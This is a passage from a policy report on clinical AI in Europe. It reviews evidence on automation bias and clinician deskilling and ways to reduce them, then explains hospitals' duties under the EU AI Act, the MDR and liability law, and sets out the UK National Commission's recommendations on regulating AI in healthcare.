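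Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them a hospital could drop. An emergency department at night may have none of them. A doctor there who sees an AI's suggestion before examining the patient, with no second reader, works in conditions closer to those of the Dratsch experiment, although her device will probably be wrong less often.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

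During a colonoscopy, AI can mark suspected polyps on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of examinations with the AI and 40.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who use such AI perform when it is off.

A study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The difference remained after adjustment for other factors.

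A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed between the two periods, and detection could have changed with the season or for some other reason. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. The result is a good reason to worry about deskilling, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

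The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

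AI helped the less experienced group while it was on, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. However, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors, such as a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the six found fewer polyps after AI than before, and three found more. The less experienced doctors took about two years on average to complete the trial, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some deskilling.

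Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both studies are right, the effect may be a temporary loss of vigilance that disappears once a doctor readjusts to working without AI. That would still matter to a patient whose colonoscopy is done while the AI is out of order.

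### Comparing the remedies

**General AI courses** are the easiest remedy to organise, but there is little evidence that they protect against wrong outputs. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

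The physicians with correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, assuming the others were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

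This trial can't show whether AI training works, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. It does show that a hospital can't treat a course certificate as evidence that a doctor will catch errors. A general warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

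**Showing uncertainty.** Showing clinicians how uncertain an output is has the most direct support from a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations alone or with two additions: a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, averaged from three language models. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

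This gain would probably be smaller in a hospital. If all of it came from the three misleading cases, W rose by about 15 points, which would add only 1.5 points to joint accuracy with a device that is right 90% of the time. Other language models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves. Still, the physicians in both groups already had AI training, so the signals evidently helped beyond that training. Unlike an earlier course, a signal tied to the case also reaches the clinician when she needs it.

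The evidence on explanations of AI outputs is mixed. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and accuracy, but also raised concerns about overreliance. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

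The format of an AI's output seems to affect both how accurate clinicians are and how often they follow wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses brought no significant improvement. When both GPT-4's first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list in 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for either of the other formats.

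Step-by-step reasoning therefore made radiologists no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than a bare answer did. Part of its advantage may be that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare answer). The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

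Citations can mislead in a similar way. In the CORA study, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. Some may have rated a source as supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them, so the citation may not have caused the switch.

**Recording one's own opinion first** gives the clinician a judgement to compare with the output. The German safety net worked this way, and this remedy has the best results in routine care, though PRAIM didn't test it separately. The protection is only partial. Physicians in the CORA study also answered first, but they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong, and they didn't adopt its answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA was right and they were not.

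An early commitment can therefore make people stubborn as well as independent. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more when they came before physicians had formed their first ideas. But *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. Whatever the effect on accuracy, having staff answer before they see the AI's output lets a hospital calculate R and W for its own staff, if the software stores their first and final answers for later comparison with the actual diagnoses.

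**Practice on the device's own errors** seems promising but is largely untested. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, along with a pause whenever the output conflicts with what the clinician sees at the bedside. None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised tested such practice. A hospital could take the cases from its silent run before launch, since it already knows which of those outputs were wrong. The exercise should also include plenty of correct outputs. If half the examples are errors, staff may become too suspicious of a device that is usually right, and the loss in R could outweigh the gain in W.

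**Periods of work without AI** address deskilling, but the evidence for them is indirect. The Norwegian doctors' results after the AI was removed suggest that skills can survive exposure to it, but the study did not compare regular AI-free days with continuous use. Inexperienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in about three more patients per hundred with AI than after it was removed, so AI-free days may reduce detection now to protect skills a hospital may need later. The hospital could limit this loss by having staff read stored images without AI instead, which would also show whether their unaided accuracy is falling. For colonoscopy, where stored images are a poor substitute for handling the instrument, a few AI-free sessions a year with a colleague watching the screen might be a reasonable compromise.

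## What EU law requires of hospitals and their staff

Hospitals that have staff practise on a device's errors, or work some sessions without AI, usually do so by choice. EU law regulates medical device manufacturers in detail but leaves the regulation of users mostly to national law. The AI Act is due to change this in August 2028, unless a reform of the MDR first removes most AI medical devices from the Act's scope.

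### Duties under the MDR and national law

The MDR binds hospitals mainly when they act as manufacturers, for example by building software for their own patients. It does not require a hospital that buys a device to test it locally or train its users.

National law fills part of the gap. In Germany, only people with suitable training, or with the necessary knowledge and experience, may use a medical device, and staff normally need instruction in handling it first. The instruction requirement makes sense for an infusion pump, but for AI software, half an hour on where to click would probably satisfy it, even if nobody mentioned what the software tends to miss.

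### Which devices count as high-risk

The AI Act reserves most of its detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. Most AI devices in class IIa or above therefore qualify, including qXR and Annalise. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, from the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that some class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, may fall outside the definition. Software that a hospital builds under the MDR's in-house exemption seems to fall outside it for the same reason. The strictest rules on use would then not apply to the tools that receive the least outside scrutiny.

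Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot as a diagnostic aid for its wards could take on these obligations, unless it meets the conditions for in-house devices. A doctor asking ChatGPT about a patient does not make it high-risk, and changing an alert threshold within the limits given in the instructions should not trigger the obligations either.

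### Information and human oversight

Article 13 requires the manufacturer of a high-risk device to make it transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must give the device's accuracy and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of patients and describe the training and test data. They must explain how to oversee and maintain the device and, where relevant, how to collect its logs.

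This is considerably more specific than the MDR's undefined "performance characteristics". A manufacturer that knew its mammography software gave cancers much lower scores on Philips machines could hardly justify leaving that out. Article 13 helps less with weaknesses that nobody has looked for, and the words "when appropriate" give a manufacturer some room to decide that one overall figure is enough.

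Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the device so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the device can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- stop the device.

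The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the device or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. In German breast screening, Vara's delayed alert was an example of the first and the consensus conference was an example of the second.

Article 14 goes further than the MDR by naming automation bias, but it only requires the manufacturer to enable staff to "remain aware" of this bias. Some manufacturers will probably argue that a warning in the instructions is enough, although clinicians have followed wrong advice even after such a warning. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how often clinicians accept the device's errors. Technical standards could add such a test, but they are delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges the delay.

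Article 9 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, also requires the manufacturer to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the hospital's staff, and to provide training where appropriate. A manufacturer whose system will be used on night shifts in small hospitals, for example, shouldn't assume that the user will be a senior radiologist with plenty of time.

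### The hospital's own duties

Article 26 matters most to hospitals because it binds them directly. The sepsis alert on the invented surgical ward is a rough example of how the article would apply.

The hospital must take measures to ensure that staff use the device according to its instructions. If the manufacturer excludes pregnant women, the hospital needs to keep their records out of the device or at least make sure nobody acts on their scores. The hospital must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's purpose. If nurses enter observations four hours late, the hospital could fail to meet this requirement.

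The hospital must then assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 26 doesn't specify whether these people are the nurses who see each alert or the device lead who reviews the monthly figures. A cautious hospital would train both. Authority may be harder to provide than training, given how readily the radiographers in LungIMPACT deferred to AI flags. A hospital that wants staff to override the device has to make clear that it will support them if a reasonable override turns out badly.

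The hospital must monitor the device in use according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the device as instructed endangers patients, it must inform the manufacturer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the manufacturer immediately. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm that a system causes "indirectly", so it can cover harm that results when a clinician acts on a software error.

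This last duty would fill a gap in the MDR, which doesn't oblige hospitals to report incidents. But the hospital still has to notice the incidents, and Article 26 requires it to check patients' later outcomes only as far as the instructions do. The article also doesn't expressly require a silent run or any other local test before launch.

Article 26 requires a hospital to tell people that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them only if the system is listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnostic devices, so a woman whose mammogram is analysed with AI may have to rely on national law to find out.

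Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine public bodies, which include many hospitals.

### AI literacy

Article 4 covers **AI literacy**, the skills and knowledge needed to use AI with awareness of its benefits, limits and risks. It applies to every organisation that provides or uses AI systems, high-risk or not.

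From February 2025, EU law required hospitals to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. According to the text quoted by Osborne Clarke, hospitals must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. They must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the AI, and on whom.

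The European Parliament and Council say that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would particularly burden smaller companies. That is a reasonable argument for leniency towards a small business that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but it is much less convincing for a hospital with thousands of staff, which already requires many of them to repeat their resuscitation training.

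The practical difference may be modest, since the old wording didn't guarantee anything either. An inspector could previously have asked whether a nurse knew enough for her work, whereas the hospital can now answer that it offered her a course. A general online course for all staff would probably be enough to comply, although there is little evidence that such courses help clinicians catch wrong outputs. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and hospitals would benefit if some covered the errors of a particular device.

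Article 26's requirement of "necessary competence" is stricter, and the legislators did not add a similar disclaimer to it. From August 2028, a hospital would have to show that the people overseeing a high-risk device are competent to do so. Until then, the AI Act sets no minimum level of competence for clinicians who use AI devices.

### What applies now and what comes later

The Digital Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Some summaries give a different date, including Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, which puts adoption in June. That probably refers to the votes approving the text, by the Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

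The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. For most AI medical devices, they will now apply from 2 August 2028, as Arthur Cox notes. The rules for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, apply from 2 December 2027.

| Duty | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Follow national rules on staff, equipment and standards of care | National law | Now |
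| Meet the conditions for devices the hospital builds itself | MDR | Now |
| Support the AI literacy of staff | AI Act, Article 4 | Now |
| Supply instructions and oversight features that meet the AI Act (manufacturer) | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the device and keep its logs | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital that buys a chest X-ray tool today therefore has no duty under the AI Act to appoint a trained overseer for it. The hospital can still ask the manufacturer for the information in Article 13 and make supplying it a term of the contract, which is probably the easiest way to get it before 2028.

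Some devices may remain exempt even after that date. Under Article 111 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules cover high-risk systems already on the market when they start to apply only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious whether a public hospital counts as a public authority here, or how large a software update must be to count as significant. A department with two similar products could have full legal duties for the newer one and hardly any for the older one.

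### The proposal to move medical devices

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The MDR is in Section A, so a high-risk medical device has to comply with both laws. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board issued guidance on how the two laws apply together (MDCG, 2025). Manufacturers can combine the documentation, quality systems and surveillance that both laws require. The MDR's rules on clinical evaluation stay the same, while the AI Act adds requirements such as data governance, transparency and human oversight. The guidance is still useful on how the two laws interact, but its dates are no longer current.

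In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to end this arrangement as part of its wider reform of the MDR, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023. The proposal would move the MDR and the IVDR, the related regulation on diagnostic tests, from Section A to Section B of Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

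Under Article 2(2) of the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI systems in Section B products. These articles deal mainly with classification, real-world testing, amendments to other laws and later reviews. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, also apply, but only if the product law has taken over the high-risk requirements. Articles 4, 13, 14 and 26 are not listed, so none of them would apply directly to a high-risk medical device if it fell under Section B.

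The Commission could restore parts of Articles 13 and 14 through the MDR. For products already in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, it must take account of the AI Act's technical requirements when it writes certain detailed rules. Those requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 (Chapter III, Section 2), so they do not include Articles 4 and 26. A similar arrangement for medical devices could therefore restore the manufacturer's duties on information and oversight, but not the hospital's duty to train overseers and monitor the device.

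Losing Article 4 would, oddly, leave a hospital with a duty to support the AI literacy of staff who use a chatbot to draft letters, but not of staff who use a high-risk sepsis alert. In practice, one general course would cover both groups, which reduces the effect of this gap. Losing Article 26 would be much more serious, because the MDR contains almost nothing that could replace it.

### The manufacturers' case

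MedTech Europe (2026), the medical technology industry's European association, argues that making AI requirements part of the MDR and IVDR would avoid overlapping obligations while maintaining high standards. The obligations do overlap. The AI Act and the device regulations both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and surveillance after sale, so a manufacturer that has to satisfy both may do some of the work twice.

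Double regulation could also delay useful products. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) acknowledges that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices followed the introduction of the current device rules. The number of new CE-marked radiology AI products also fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, possibly in part because of the MDR. If notified bodies now have to check compliance with another law before its standards are ready, small companies may wait or sell elsewhere. Industry wants simpler rules, and experts at a conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

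Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, with oversight measures suited to the device's risk and autonomy. Another objection is that it could force people to intervene where they add nothing, but this seems to be a misreading. An automated insulin pump, for example, would be of little use if somebody had to confirm every small change in the dose. The worry is more understandable for ChestLink, because its main benefit is that no radiologist reads the normal X-rays. A hospital could perhaps comply by having a radiologist check a sample every day and letting her switch the software off. But if regulators wanted her to look at every image, the product would lose its main benefit.

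Article 26 mostly gives hospitals duties that the MDR doesn't contain, so the complaint about duplication is weak in their case, though it is fair about manufacturers' paperwork.

The Digital Omnibus also offers a narrower remedy. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a law such as the MDR gives equal or better protection. Article 26 is outside this range, so the hospital's duties under it would not change. The Commission could plausibly find that the MDR already covers parts of Article 13, but it would struggle to find an equivalent to Article 14. These limits would remove real duplication, though manufacturers would have only a year to adapt between that deadline and the start of the high-risk rules.

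### The doctors' and hospitals' case

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, opposes the move. It gave its reasons on 10 March 2026 in *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices*. It also signed an open letter with HOPE, the European hospital federation, calling for safe, transparent and accountable AI in medical devices.

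CPME's president, Ole Johan Bakke, warned that essential safeguards such as human oversight were at risk, and that losing them "could erode the trust of doctors" and slow the uptake of AI. He wants certified devices to address risks specific to AI, including bias and declining performance, with the AI Act complementing the MDR. His point about oversight is strong, since the MDR has no equivalent of Article 14. His claim about trust is harder to judge, because the European radiology survey suggests that doctors already use many devices without knowing much about the law behind them.

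Christian Lovis, who leads CPME's work on AI, argued that tools such as large language models differ from traditional devices because training, tuning and prompting can change what they do. AI agents can also influence care without waiting for a human. This argument works well for a language model that plans a patient's tests, but less well for a fixed chest X-ray model, whose manufacturer already has to submit important changes to a notified body.

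CPME's vice president, Jacqueline Rossant-Lumbroso, said the AI Act gives legal certainty to healthcare providers as well as manufacturers, and makes it less likely that member states will write their own rules. If Article 26 is removed, a country that wants trained overseers and monitoring will have to legislate for them. A hospital group with sites in three countries could then face three sets of duties for the same software, the kind of duplication that manufacturers are complaining about.

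CPME specifically demands that the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 continue to apply to medical devices. Taken literally, this would keep Articles 13 and 14 in force for these devices, but not Article 26. Leaving devices in Section A, which CPME also wants, would keep all three in force.

### Where the reform stands

During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) describes the Parliament's proposal as deleting all of Section A and transferring its content to Section B, a change that went well beyond medical devices.

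The final deal of 7 May kept medical devices in Section A, and the new Article 2(13) was the main concession to critics of double regulation. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026) immediately announced that the association would concentrate on the MDR reform, where the Commission's proposal to move the devices out of Section A was still pending.

In June, the Council of the European Union reported that several member states favoured limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements into the device rules. The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December to keep the Commission's proposal largely intact, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

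On 8 December, the member states agreed a common position that includes plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that negotiations can start once the full Parliament has adopted its position. The member states also want to end routine five-yearly recertification for most devices. For AI products, this would remove a scheduled outside check at a point when their performance may have started to drift.

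The German testing industry has criticised both texts. On the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed some progress in the member states' position but criticised its lower safety requirements for AI. The association has a financial interest, since its members include notified bodies that charge for these assessments. Its warning may still be right, but a hospital federation with no financial interest in them would be a more credible source.

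The Commission, the health committee and several member states are leaning towards reducing the AI Act's role, so some reduction now looks more likely than not, though negotiations could still change the details considerably. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network supports putting AI rules into the MDR but expects a "disorderly transition". If the reform takes effect before 2 August 2028 and leaves Article 2(2) unchanged, Article 26 may never apply to most AI medical devices.

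### Liability for a wrong output

Neither the AI Act nor the MDR sets how much compensation a patient receives when a clinician's mistake and a device's error together cause harm. Claims against a clinician or hospital fall under national law and usually depend on whether the clinician acted as a careful colleague would have. The hospital or its insurer often pays for mistakes by employed staff. A claim against the manufacturer depends on whether the product was defective.

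| What happened | Clinician or hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| She followed a wrong output | At risk if a careful colleague would have noticed the error | At risk if the device was defective |
| She overrode a correct output | At risk if she had no good reason | Usually safe, unless a fault such as a misleading display contributed |
| She used the device on a patient it wasn't meant for | At greater risk | Safer, but must allow for foreseeable misuse |
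| The hospital ignored signs that the device was failing | Hospital at risk for poor organisation | At risk if the device was defective |

A CE mark helps to explain why a clinician trusted a device, but it doesn't excuse her from looking at the patient, and the law doesn't generally require her to follow an alert. In court, though, overriding a correct alert may look worse than accepting a wrong one, because there is a record of the warning she overrode, whereas if she accepted a wrong alert she can point out that the device was certified. Clinicians who worry about this may follow the device more often than they should, so it would help them to record a short reason whenever they override it.

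The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, should make claims against manufacturers easier. It explicitly treats software as a product, and the patient has to show only that the software was defective and caused the injury, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as Qure.ai is, the patient can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026.

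A device is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so missing a tumour doesn't by itself make it defective. If the instructions give a sensitivity of 90%, the manufacturer has disclosed that the device will miss some cancers. The patient has a better case if the true figure was 70%, or if the manufacturer knew about a weakness on certain scanners and didn't mention it.

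A patient would normally find any of this very hard to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult but the patient shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must also presume them. The manufacturer can challenge these presumptions.

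The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes a patient by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the device's error, even if the doctor missed it because of automation bias. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law, so a hospital that trained none of its staff could still have to pay part of the compensation.

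These rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Most of the AI now in hospitals remains under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient may therefore find it easier to prove a claim against the manufacturer of a new device than against the hospital that used it badly.

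From August 2028, a breach of Article 26 could help such a patient, because courts in many countries treat a broken legal duty as evidence of fault. If medical devices move to Section B, the patient's lawyer will have to show, without relying on Article 26, what a careful hospital would have done.

The logs could be decisive evidence in either kind of claim, since they may show what the device reported and when. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the device's purpose, and for at least six months. But a missed cancer can take years to be discovered, and the directive gives patients three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have no evidence of whether its doctor ignored the device's output or the device failed.

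## What national regulators and health services have done

In Europe, the rules a hospital must follow between buying a device and first using it on a patient are mainly national. England has had a standard for this stage for more than a decade, and the UK government has now promised a much larger reform. Germany, France and the Netherlands each regulate part of this stage differently.

### England's clinical safety standards

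Two NHS standards cover the safety of health IT in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product, usually a hospital trust. NHS England treats both as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover software that supports direct patient care, whether or not it counts as a medical device.

Under each standard, the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The manufacturer records what could go wrong with its product in a hazard log, then argues in a safety case that the remaining risks are acceptable. The hospital receives these documents but has to produce its own versions before the product goes live, because some hazards are local. A manufacturer can't know, for example, that one ward tends to enter observations late. The hospital must also revise its documents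 when the product or its use changes significantly.

The entry below is for the sepsis alert on the hypothetical surgical ward, where 40 in every 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the alert misses 16 of those 40.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient develops sepsis and the device does not alert. |
| Causes | The blood count isn't back, staff entered observations late, or the score stayed below the threshold. A nurse then takes the silence as a sign that the patient is well. |
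| Effect | The patient gets antibiotics late and may suffer organ failure or die. |
| Risk before controls | Severity major, likelihood high: 4 out of 5 |
| Manufacturer's control | The screen shows "no score yet" until the blood count arrives. |
| Hospital's controls | Nurses keep to the normal observation schedule and call the doctor about any patient who worries them. Training includes cases the device missed. The device lead reviews every sepsis case without an alert each month. |
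| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood low: 3 out of 5 |

The scores come from a matrix in the NHS guidance that combines severity with likelihood. The death of one patient counts as "major". The hospital must reduce a risk of 4 and may accept a 3 only if further reduction is impractical, so the safety officer must explain why the ward can't do more. She could lower the alert threshold. That would catch some of the 16 missed patients but add to the roughly 58 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and nurses might start to ignore the device. If she decides against lowering it, she should record why.

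None of these controls makes the device any better at finding sepsis. It still misses 16 patients, and the controls affect what the nurses do next. Suppose the silence delayed treatment for four of the 16 before the controls and for one afterwards. The harm would then fall by three quarters with exactly the same software. In practice the officer will rarely have such figures and will have to estimate the likelihood. (In this case the estimate matters less than one might think, because "medium" and "low" both give a 3 when the severity is major.)

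The two standards predate most of the AI now in hospitals, and they don't require a silent run or set a minimum accuracy. No outside body normally approves the safety case before launch. That may be one reason local validation and stopping rules were less complete than procurement work when the two NHS deployments described earlier went live.

### The National Commission

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Two NHS doctors led it, and more than 12,000 people contributed evidence. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who are satisfied with the rules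 rarely answer such calls, so the 73% is a poor guide to opinion across the NHS.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It mainly argues that a single assessment before sale doesn't suit products that change quickly and behave differently from one hospital to the next.

**Lifecycle regulation.** The Commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had performed well on real patients. This would produce the evidence that conformity assessment lacks. However, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that the early sites would be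 healthcare providers that can demonstrate they are ready for AI. Those are probably the best-organised hospitals in the country, so a device that does well there could still do badly in a small hospital with nobody to monitor it.

Another recommendation is to create a way to identify each AI device in use, including its version. This could be very useful because a hospital that sees its alert rate jump could check whether an update was the cause. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists this among five key recommendations.

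The Commission also found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks. It thinks some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them.

Under the Commission's "shared-responsibility model", manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have defined duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would state which risk controls each side has promised. The Commission hopes this will prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Contracts would help with some of this, for example by giving the device lead time to check the threshold if the manufacturer promises to warn the hospital before each update. But nurses are not parties to the contract, and a trust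 could promise to monitor a device without giving any staff time to do it.

The health departments would also develop an "AI readiness toolbox" to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a particular product. Hospitals would share their own methods in return. This could mean that a small trust doesn't have to write its first hazard log for an AI tool from scratch.

Healthcare professionals need clarity on their responsibilities when they use AI, according to the Commission's report as summarised by Bone (2026) in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) adds that the recommendations could strengthen training and give professionals better information about AI tools. Whether this protects patients will depend on what the training covers. The Royal College of Radiologists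 has promised a national lecture series on AI for all doctors, but each hospital would still have to teach staff about the errors its own devices make.

In a less prominent recommendation, the Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people work with a device, and to have them apply it from development through testing. HSSIB praises this recommendation in particular in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). HSSIB investigates patient safety problems in England, so it sees many of the cases in which a product that looked usable went wrong on a ward. The guidance could ask manufacturers to test what users do when the output is wrong.

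The Commission recommends more regular reports on how devices perform, and a process for manufacturers to report declining accuracy. It also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients in the UK report problems with medicines and devices. The performance reports probably matter more, because they don't depend on staff noticing an error. The public would also be able to search for safety information on a specific device, including adverse incidents.

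### What has a date, money or legal force

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, and MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) lists initial next steps for each. But acceptance doesn't change the law, and the Commission was an advisory body with no statutory powers. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the main dates.

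| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Open applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's test scheme | 6 October 2026 |
| Publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
| Begin consulting on which AI products count as devices, and in which class | 2027 |
| Publish a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |

Two of these four commitments lead to further documents about what to do. The draft guidance won't bind anyone until the MHRA finalises it, and may not even then. The government has undertaken only to explore staged authorisation. The Commission also proposed fines for manufacturers that break the rules. New classes would require changes to the UK's device regulations, and tougher fines probably would too.

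British regulations that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. As in the EU, these duties apply to manufacturers, not ward staff.

The MHRA has secured £1.2 million a year for AI Airlock from 2026 to 2029. The total of £3.6 million is about a sixth of NHS England's £21 million fund for diagnostic AI. Monitoring would cost hospitals far more, since each would need staff time for every device it uses.

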